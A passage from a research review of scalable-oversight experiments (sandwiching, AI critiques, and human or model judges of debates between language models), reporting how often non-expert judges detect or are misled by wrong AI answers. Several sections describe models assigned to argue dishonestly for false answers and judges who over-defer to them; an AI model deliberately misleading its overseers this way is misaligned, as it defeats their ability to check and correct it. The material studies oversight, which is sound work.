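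Reviews of the school research are similarly mixed. The November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, covers 52 papers with methods that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that they came from a pool of 1,686. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In an earlier edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) judged AI tutors that reason step by step more promising than general chatbots. They also found that students' results can improve when AI gives feedback to human tutors.

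Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, writes that in January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomised trials, and saw some cause for optimism. Uniformly positive summaries deserve less trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of many studies on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

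### A theory of learning by checking

In most of these trials, people learned less when the AI let them skip the work. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) turns this observation into a mathematical model in which people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, whatever prompts them to check. Trattner has simulated the model, but nobody has yet tested it on people.

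Suppose somebody claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A person who trusts the assistant can copy this verdict without reading about the trial. Another person might ask whether the athletes resemble the adults in the claim. This is a *check*, an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence, even if it leads to the wrong answer. Everyone then reads a correct explanation of the rule from a source other than the assistant.

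People who think that the assistant is reliable will check less. The model describes their belief with a weighted average:

r = (κ × r₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here r₀ is the reliability a person has been told to expect, κ is the number of verdicts that carry as much weight with them as that statement, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is the number of those that proved right. Suppose they are told that the assistant is right 80% of the time, give that statement the weight of ten verdicts, and then see 20 verdicts, all correct. Perceived reliability rises from 0.8 to (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20) = 28/30, or about 0.93.

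In the simulations, the chance that an average person checks a claim is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x rises with the person's doubt, 1 − r. With x = −2 + 12(1 − r), which is near the middle of the range that Trattner assumed, the example works out as follows:

| | Perceived reliability | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Before any verdicts | 0.80 | 60% |
| After 20 verdicts, all correct | 0.93 | 23% |
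| After 20 verdicts, 4 of them wrong | 0.80 | 60% |

An assistant that never errs may gradually lead people to stop checking its claims. Under what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, a more reliable assistant could leave people less able to judge for themselves, even if they read a correct explanation after every claim. Checking a claim strengthens a person's memory of the rule much more than reading an explanation without checking. The memory fades unless the person uses the rule again.

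A task can also require people to make the check. They might be asked which change to the sports drink trial would alter the verdict, rather than for the verdict itself: running it for ten weeks instead of eight, or running it in adults who rarely exercise. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so they have to apply the rule. If the theory is right, warning people that the assistant sometimes errs should help them learn from tasks where they could otherwise copy its verdicts, but make no difference in tasks that already require the check.

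Trattner simulated practice on 24 claims, followed by a test 90 days later. When the assistant was always right and the simulated people were told so, they checked 16% of claims. They checked 40% when warned about errors that never came, and 57% when the assistant did make the expected errors. Compared with the first condition, accuracy on the later test was typically 2.4 percentage points higher with the warning alone, 3.6 points higher with real errors and 5.8 points higher when the task forced people to check every claim. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they show what the theory implies but aren't evidence for it.

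The gains depend heavily on how much people learn from an explanation without checking anything. The main simulations assume that they learn at most 30% as much this way as they do from a check. If they learn 60% as much, the typical gain from forcing every check falls from 5.8 points to 1.0. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, and a judge who knows far less than the model is a beginner. Checking may therefore matter least for such judges, who are the people oversight plans most need to teach.

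The nutrition experiments also fit the theory only with a qualification. People who chose an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation had a chance to check, and the explanation they then read was correct, but they didn't learn. Trattner places this outside the theory's scope, because the explanation came from the AI along with its recommendation, before people knew whether they were right. That is consistent, but it means that checking isn't enough without an explanation that people can trust and will read.

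The most distinctive prediction is that a warning makes no difference once the task forces people to check. Testing this properly would take about 530 people in each group, enough to show that any difference is smaller than two percentage points. Even a test that large might not rule out the rival theory that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, because in Trattner's simulations that effect was often less than one percentage point when the task already forced a check.

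If the theory holds, developers could train judges on claims that experts have settled, require a check on each one, and include some of the model's real errors. But for the claims that matter most for oversight, nobody can supply the correct explanation afterwards. Trattner does not address practice without such feedback or everyday use in which errors go unnoticed. A judge who moved from this training to unsettled claims would be in that position. The model would seem right time after time, and the judge would have less and less reason to check.

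## Experiments in which non-experts question a model and judge its answer

Researchers can score a judge's verdict only if someone knows the right answer, so they need questions that experts can answer and the judges can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual design, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who know too little to do the task or check the model's work, and that of experts, who can do both.

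Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. A group of people without medical training tries to get a language model to give only sound advice. They may use the model however they like but may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. The model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, clinicians check the results. If the clinicians find errors, the researchers change the method and try again.

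The non-experts can't do this scoring themselves, because the gaps in knowledge that lead them to a wrong verdict also keep them from noticing the mistake. The experts must not help before the end, because a good result might then come from their knowledge rather than from the method. The eventual goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could do the final check if a model outperformed the best experts.

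### The founding experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They simplified it by using answer keys in place of experts and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of around 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. In both tasks, participants could question the model freely and restart the conversation to see whether it would repeat its claims.

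| | Exam questions | Questions on stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model scored about ten points above the model's best unaided score, so they beat the deference baseline. People have done this in few later experiments. But the human results come from only four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and left one out of each analysis because that person scored far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). Such people weren't non-experts in the relevant sense, but leaving them out makes it harder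 to see cases where the model didn't help.

Participants also became overconfident. Their combined vote reached 99%, the highest confidence the scale allowed, on 84 of the exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. A developer who accepted all of these answers would have accepted about 16 errors.

The two tasks gave people different ways to detect the model's errors. With the stories, they could ask for a quotation and look for it in the text, which required little understanding of the plot. The exam questions had no accompanying text to search. Participants asked about individual facts before showing the model the whole question, or restarted the conversation and asked about each answer as a separate true-or-false question. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning.

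### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts to see whether this questioning explained the gain on the exam questions, in which case longer conversations might be expected to produce better answers. Participants instead sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5), and they did best when they sent none. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 5.8 messages against 3.6. On the stories, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

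Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57%, as the unaided participants did. If the same person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, they will score about 76%, close to the real participants' 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know. Still, a person using the model can reach this score without noticing any flaws in its reasoning.

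This strategy helps only on questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, someone who knows 43% of the answers adds 18 points to the score of a model that is right 57% of the time, four points if the model is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point if it is right 99% of the time. On harder questions, the person would also know fewer than 43% of the answers. The person never catches an error on a question they couldn't already answer, which is the kind of error scalable oversight is meant to catch.

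The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions would also lead to long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people used. Careful questioning may also have improved the model's answers. Bowman and colleagues noticed that participants' simple, systematic questions seemed to make the model argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when asked directly. People who then accepted its answer would still be deferring to the model, even though the answer was better.

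The voting results also suggest that deference mattered more on the exam questions, though there were too few people to be sure. Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. Combining four people's exam answers raised accuracy by about nine points without the model but by less than three with it, as one would expect if several people had accepted the same wrong answer. On the stories, where people could check the text separately, voting with the model's help added nine points.

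### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they wanted (typically about seven minutes), and answered again.

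Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They were somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average shift in opinion would take an undecided person to 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

The cases where the model's original answer was wrong are more informative. There were 192, one for each person, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues break down those 72 in the extended version of their paper. In 20, the model supported the right answer this time, so the person could get it right by deferring to it. Another 12 involved slips, a broken rule, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from the information it gave, or both. So questioning exposed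 about one in five of the 192 wrong answers, at least in a model this prone to contradicting itself.

Half the participants also saw arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the benefit appeared only where the model's original answer was wrong. But the arguments made people move less towards the model's answer overall, and the researchers found no significant evidence that people became more selective about when to move towards it. They may have become warier of the model without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their fact-checking experiments, where raters who saw two opposing analyses did not over-rely on the AI but also gained nothing when it was right.

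Recchia and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 one of each participant's conversations and told it to question its own answers in the same way on 72 new problems. Imitating the most successful participant raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, though with 192 people to choose from, luck may explain some of the gain. The researchers think this participant's long exchanges mainly gave the model more room to reconsider, so the method may add little to a model that already reasons at length before answering.

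### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Study 2, the source of the Lojban example at the start, gave people more time and better evidence. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each over several weeks. GPT-4 answered 36 of the questions correctly. Participants read each answer and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

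The group with this guidance scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search turns up nothing against it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should raise their confidence from 75% to 81%. But confidence in the exposed answers should fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 57%. In Study 2, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Either people gave supporting evidence too much weight, or what they found online about those 12 questions was misleading. Recchia and colleagues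 give the first explanation, which is why they named the paper after confirmation bias.

Participants' accounts support the first explanation. Several said they grew more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One understood parts of a legal question but not enough to decide, and leaned towards the AI's answer because it was right more often than not. Participants relied on the AI in these ways even though they knew it made mistakes. Jain and colleagues' raters also over-relied on the AI when it gave both its reasoning and its verdict, despite repeated warnings that its material could be misleading.

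In the first wave of the experiment, people with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). In the second wave, which had fewer participants and offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, there was no detectable difference. The guidance may have failed because it was poor. Specialists reviewed it for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

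Ten more people researched the same questions without any AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the scores was 12 points in this group and four points among people who had GPT-4's answers without the guidance. The AI's answers may have led people to similar verdicts, which would raise weak judges' scores and lower strong judges' scores. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

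### Critiques as help for the judge

A model can also help a judge by criticizing an answer instead of defending it. In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a model's critiques raised the share of planted flaws that people found from 27% to 45%. The writers who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the reported criticisms valid when people had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so people weren't accepting everything the model suggested.

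Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better judgements. Saunders and colleagues had first given people critiques to help them choose the better of two summaries, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

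McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so they knew which errors a good critique should mention. They then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent 50 minutes on each review. The contractors made fewer comments than the model and often didn't know the specialised code libraries involved.

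Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and seldom wrote new ones, and their finished reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs than the model's. Removing false comments is useful, but it doesn't catch bugs that CriticGPT missed.

CriticGPT also critiqued answers that one contractor had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques gave substantially lower ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit because the 24% figure covers only answers with a reported problem. It also doesn't measure how often critiques led contractors to see flaws that weren't there.

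*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques of critiques. It reports that this helped in experiments with both human and AI critics, and suggests that each level shifts attention from details towards more general principles. If so, the judge might need less specialist knowledge at higher levels, but would depend more on lower-level critics having picked out the right details.

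*EduPanel* (2026) shows how a judge can notice an error and still do nothing about it. Researchers planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, a sensitivity of about 1.1, which is close to that of Judge B in the invented example above. But when they could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's assessment, they changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Non-experts would probably have caught fewer errors.

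Judges who read the same AI critique may also give more similar ratings. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish the effect, but if it is real, adding more judges who read the same critique would do little to correct the critique's mistakes.

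Some of the newest work on critiques and sandwiching involves few people or none. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on a weaker model's critiques, keeping only those that are relevant and lead the strong model to a correct answer, so someone must already know the correct answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses sandwiching to study how non-experts can describe a website they want by answering a series of simple questions. For its main results, one language model played the user and another scored the plans. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plans met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation and 46% when the AI asked nothing. These results concern how well users can state what they want, so they don't show whether non-experts can judge if a claim is true.

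Oversight protocols of this kind do not appear to have become standard practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

### When the AI is better than the person

The disappointing results above fit a pattern in research on human–AI teams. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to a summary by Recchia and colleagues, teams performed significantly worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to outperform that benchmark when they created content and fall below it when they made decisions. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

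Human-AI teams usually did better than either partner alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Scalable oversight is concerned with the second case, in which a person who overrules the AI often replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The pooled result measures overall performance, so, like Judge B's score, it doesn't show that the people in these teams were useless as supervisors. Many of the experiments also predate today's language models, which can answer a judge's questions as well as display a recommendation. But participants in Study 1 could question the model and still scored below it.

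### Whether the judges learned anything

Almost all of these experiments score judgments that people make while they can still see the model's help, so we can't tell from the scores whether people learned from the model or copied it.

Bowman and colleagues looked for signs of learning, because their participants saw the correct answer after every question. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model. Two of the four participants improved on the exam questions, and three of the four improved on the stories. Even a larger rise could have come from participants getting better at using the model rather than learning the subject. The researchers also didn't expect the answer to one question to help with another, because the questions were so varied. Participants later answered 100 new questions without the model, but they had taken no such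 test beforehand to compare their scores with.

The raters in Jain and colleagues' study became better at fact-checking. But each sentence they checked was about something different, so the study couldn't show whether a rater had learned a concept from the AI's explanation of one claim and used it to judge another.

Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 comes closer to a suitable design. Participants gave a probability for each of the 48 questions before they saw GPT-4's answer, and the questions came in random order over several weeks. If people learned something about hearsay from an early question on evidence law and could use it on later ones, their first guesses on that subject should have become more accurate over time. GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so researchers could also test whether people whose first guesses improved most were more likely to reject its later errors.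 They would need a larger group working without the AI for comparison, because people may learn some evidence law just by reading about it for 20 minutes at a time.

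## Experiments in which people judge after reading a debate between models

A judge who doesn't know enough to evaluate an AI's answer can usually just accept it. This doesn't work in a debate, because the two debaters give opposite answers and the judge has to choose between them. A judge who always sided with the first speaker would be right about half the time.

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters choose the adviser's answer at random, so the deference baseline is also 50%. This setup imitates a bad case in training, in which a model argues for falsehoods that the judge can't spot. But a 50% baseline is much easier to beat than the accuracy a judge would get by deferring to a capable model that gives its own answer.

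### Short debates about stories

The first tests used people as debaters. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for a right or wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could always scroll through the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

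Workers were more accurate when they had the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Of the 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

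The arguments may have failed because neither side replied to the other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added counter-arguments and gave 16 of its best judges up to five minutes for each verdict. Judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the replies. The differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped.

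### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In both of those studies, judges could search the story for themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The consultancies began months after the debates, with a partly different group of people, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

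When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 misled judges less often than people did. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% if it was a person.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between language models by having the model write 16 arguments for each turn and a second model choose the most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. In tests with model judges, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. This is encouraging for debate, since developers can expect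 models to become more persuasive.

Two of the study's results are less encouraging for plans that rely on teaching. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript, although questions should let a judge clear up whatever they haven't understood. And a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of a similar set of questions correctly, so judges might have done slightly better by accepting an honest model's answer. The 88% accuracy is therefore no evidence that judges can improve on a model that is trying to help. This doesn't make debate pointless, because it is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the model is honest.

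### Why a hidden text is not a missing concept

The judges in these two studies could have understood the story, but they didn't have access to it. Most could probably have answered the questions after half an hour of reading. In the blood-pressure drug example, the number of patients with the slow enzyme is also missing information that one quotation can supply.

To understand why 11 such patients are too few, the judge needs a concept that a quotation can't supply. The judge has to follow an explanation and see that it is right, even though an opponent's rival explanation may sound just as good. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. They add that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

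In Michael and colleagues' study, debates gave judges better-chosen evidence than consultancies did. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges did worse with them. When judges reached the wrong verdict in a consultancy, the most common reason was that they had never got the crucial passage out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have quoted it. Better-chosen evidence is valuable, but judges could use it without learning anything beyond the plot.

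In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether the benefit of debate depends on hidden text. They used weaker language models as judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, the judge was more accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden, debate helped slightly or not at all. This may be partly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so people might do better. Still, mathematics, logic and science are the subjects where a judge would need to understand something new.

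### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates for human judges without hidden text or verified quotations. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when commercial supersonic flight proved unviable.

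Before any debate, each participant chose between two general claims about the topic, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to get a roughly even mix of people who started out right and people who started out wrong. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements and said how confident they were. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and chose again. Others instead questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, and each took part only once. The study covers 507 human decisions in five experiments.

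In four of the five experiments, people answered the same question before and after hearing from the AI. For the two groups who later discussed the question, the table shows their answers from before that discussion.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
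| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Read a debate, later talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Read a debate, later talked to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |

The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). This rise probably overstates the effect, because the group started unusually low and gained more than the other two groups that read debates. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is still good evidence that people can benefit from reading a debate on a subject they don't know.

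The last two columns show that debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. People gave up 16% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 44% after questioning a single adviser. The adviser corrected slightly more wrong answers, 41% compared with 35% for debate. Questioning the adviser also raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, though they were no more accurate.

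It is unclear how judges told the honest debater from the dishonest one when they could check nothing. Prior knowledge may have helped. In the debate about American policy, the honest side says that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and many judges will have heard of Concorde even if they had forgotten it when they answered the first question. They needed one fact they could recognise rather than a new way of reasoning. The researchers describe the task as structurally simple. No outside expert checked the statements.

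The judges also did much worse than they would have by asking a model. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement on its own, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose it 85% of the time before reading any debate.

### Judges with opinions of their own

People may judge differently when they already hold a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims about the virus, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block it less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, using sources the researchers supplied. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

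Debate raised accuracy by seven percentage points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. The 15.2 points that the paper's abstract reports for the mainstream group is the difference between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered the group's accuracy, from 63.4% to about 56%. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

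The equal gains suggest that debate can also work for people who don't already accept the scientific consensus. But the sceptics started just two points behind, so their general views can't have had much effect on how they answered these particular claims. A person whose whole outlook depended on one of the claims might be much harder to persuade.

Here too, people with mainstream views moved from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). In the consultancies, judges across both groups ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Like Judge B in the invented example, they could tell right from wrong advice somewhat, but were strongly inclined to accept either. This helps explain the difference, because an inclination to accept what the AI claims doesn't favour either answer when two advisers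 disagree.

### More than one judge

Combining several judges' answers could make better use of what each has understood. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study (p = 0.028 for both increases).

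The groups were hypothetical and reuse the verdicts of people already in the table, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works. Voting also can't correct a misconception that most of the judges share. Groups in which most members started with the false general belief improved from 19% to 42%, which is still worse than guessing.

The 127 people who discussed the debate with one another were no more accurate afterwards. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Seven people changed a right answer to a wrong one, and six changed a wrong answer to a right one.

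Carro and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where some copies were told to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. When a copy that started from the true belief was alone in its answer, it gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a lone copy that started from the false belief adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. This hints that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones when all the panel members are the same model, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for each side's confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different invented backgrounds. The sample of human discussions is too small to show whether people follow either pattern.

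Developers could also act only on confident verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who had read a debate were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. This approach worked less well in Carro and colleagues' study, which used unfamiliar topics. After a debate, judges rated their confidence at 85 or more for 28% of their verdicts, and three-quarters of those were right.

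### Language models as judges

Many recent experiments use a weaker language model as the judge, because having it read thousands of debates costs little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped the judge on code and logic problems in three of five pairings of models, mainly by getting it to reject wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did better with debate. Carro and colleagues found that debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Such experiments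 can reveal how a procedure fails and which versions are worth trying on people, but not how often people would be fooled. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same debates that people had judged, its verdict matched theirs only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time expected by chance. A model judge may also have learned the answer in training, as Claude Sonnet 4 often had, and its verdicts don't show what a person would remember from a debate and use on the next question.

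### A question the debate did not cover

The human verdicts described so far all concern the question the judge had just read about. A judge can get that question right because one side argued it better, without learning anything that helps with other questions. After the debate, Carro and colleagues therefore gave 89 other people a new question about a different part of the same topic. For example, someone might answer the question about American policy, read a debate on it, and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Nobody had argued about the accident, so the judge had to work out the answer from what they had learned about supersonic aircraft. This is the closest these debate experiments come to testing learning.

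Before the debate, 45 of the 89 people (50.6%) answered the first question correctly. Afterwards, 52 of them (58.4%) answered the new one correctly. The researchers compared the second figure with the 50% expected from guessing and report a p-value of 1.0 after correcting for the many comparisons in the study. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, so guessing could have produced this result in either case. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the new question runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with no learning or a good deal of it.

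Carro and colleagues nonetheless say that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because people did about as well on the new question (58.4%) as the earlier group did on the question it had read about (57.6%). But the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have failed to transfer at all. The two groups also started at different levels. The earlier group gained 16 points and this one gained eight, on questions that may have differed in difficulty.

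The rise came entirely from people who had started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while accuracy among people who had started with the true belief fell from 73% to 71%. The first group may have begun to learn the truth, but people who had stopped trusting their old belief and were guessing would also be expected to score about 48%.

Even a clear success would have shown only a simple kind of transfer. The researchers wrote the statements so that each true one fits the general truth about its topic and each false one fits the general falsehood. A person who learned from the debate that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed could work out that the accident involved a commercial flight, without knowing anything else about the accident. After learning why 11 patients are too few, the judge in the drug case would still have to notice the same weakness in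 a trial of a different drug, where no single fact settles every question.

The test was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. If people who read such debates really get 58.4% of new questions right, a study would need about 270 participants, three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that result from guessing.

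## Experiments with wrong or misleading explanations

A debate judge sees the case for each answer, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer and one explanation. When the answer is wrong, the explanation tends to support it. Experiments on such cases are the most direct test of the third requirement, that people can reject the teacher's own false claims.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation. Two more groups, described below, saw other combinations.

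| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

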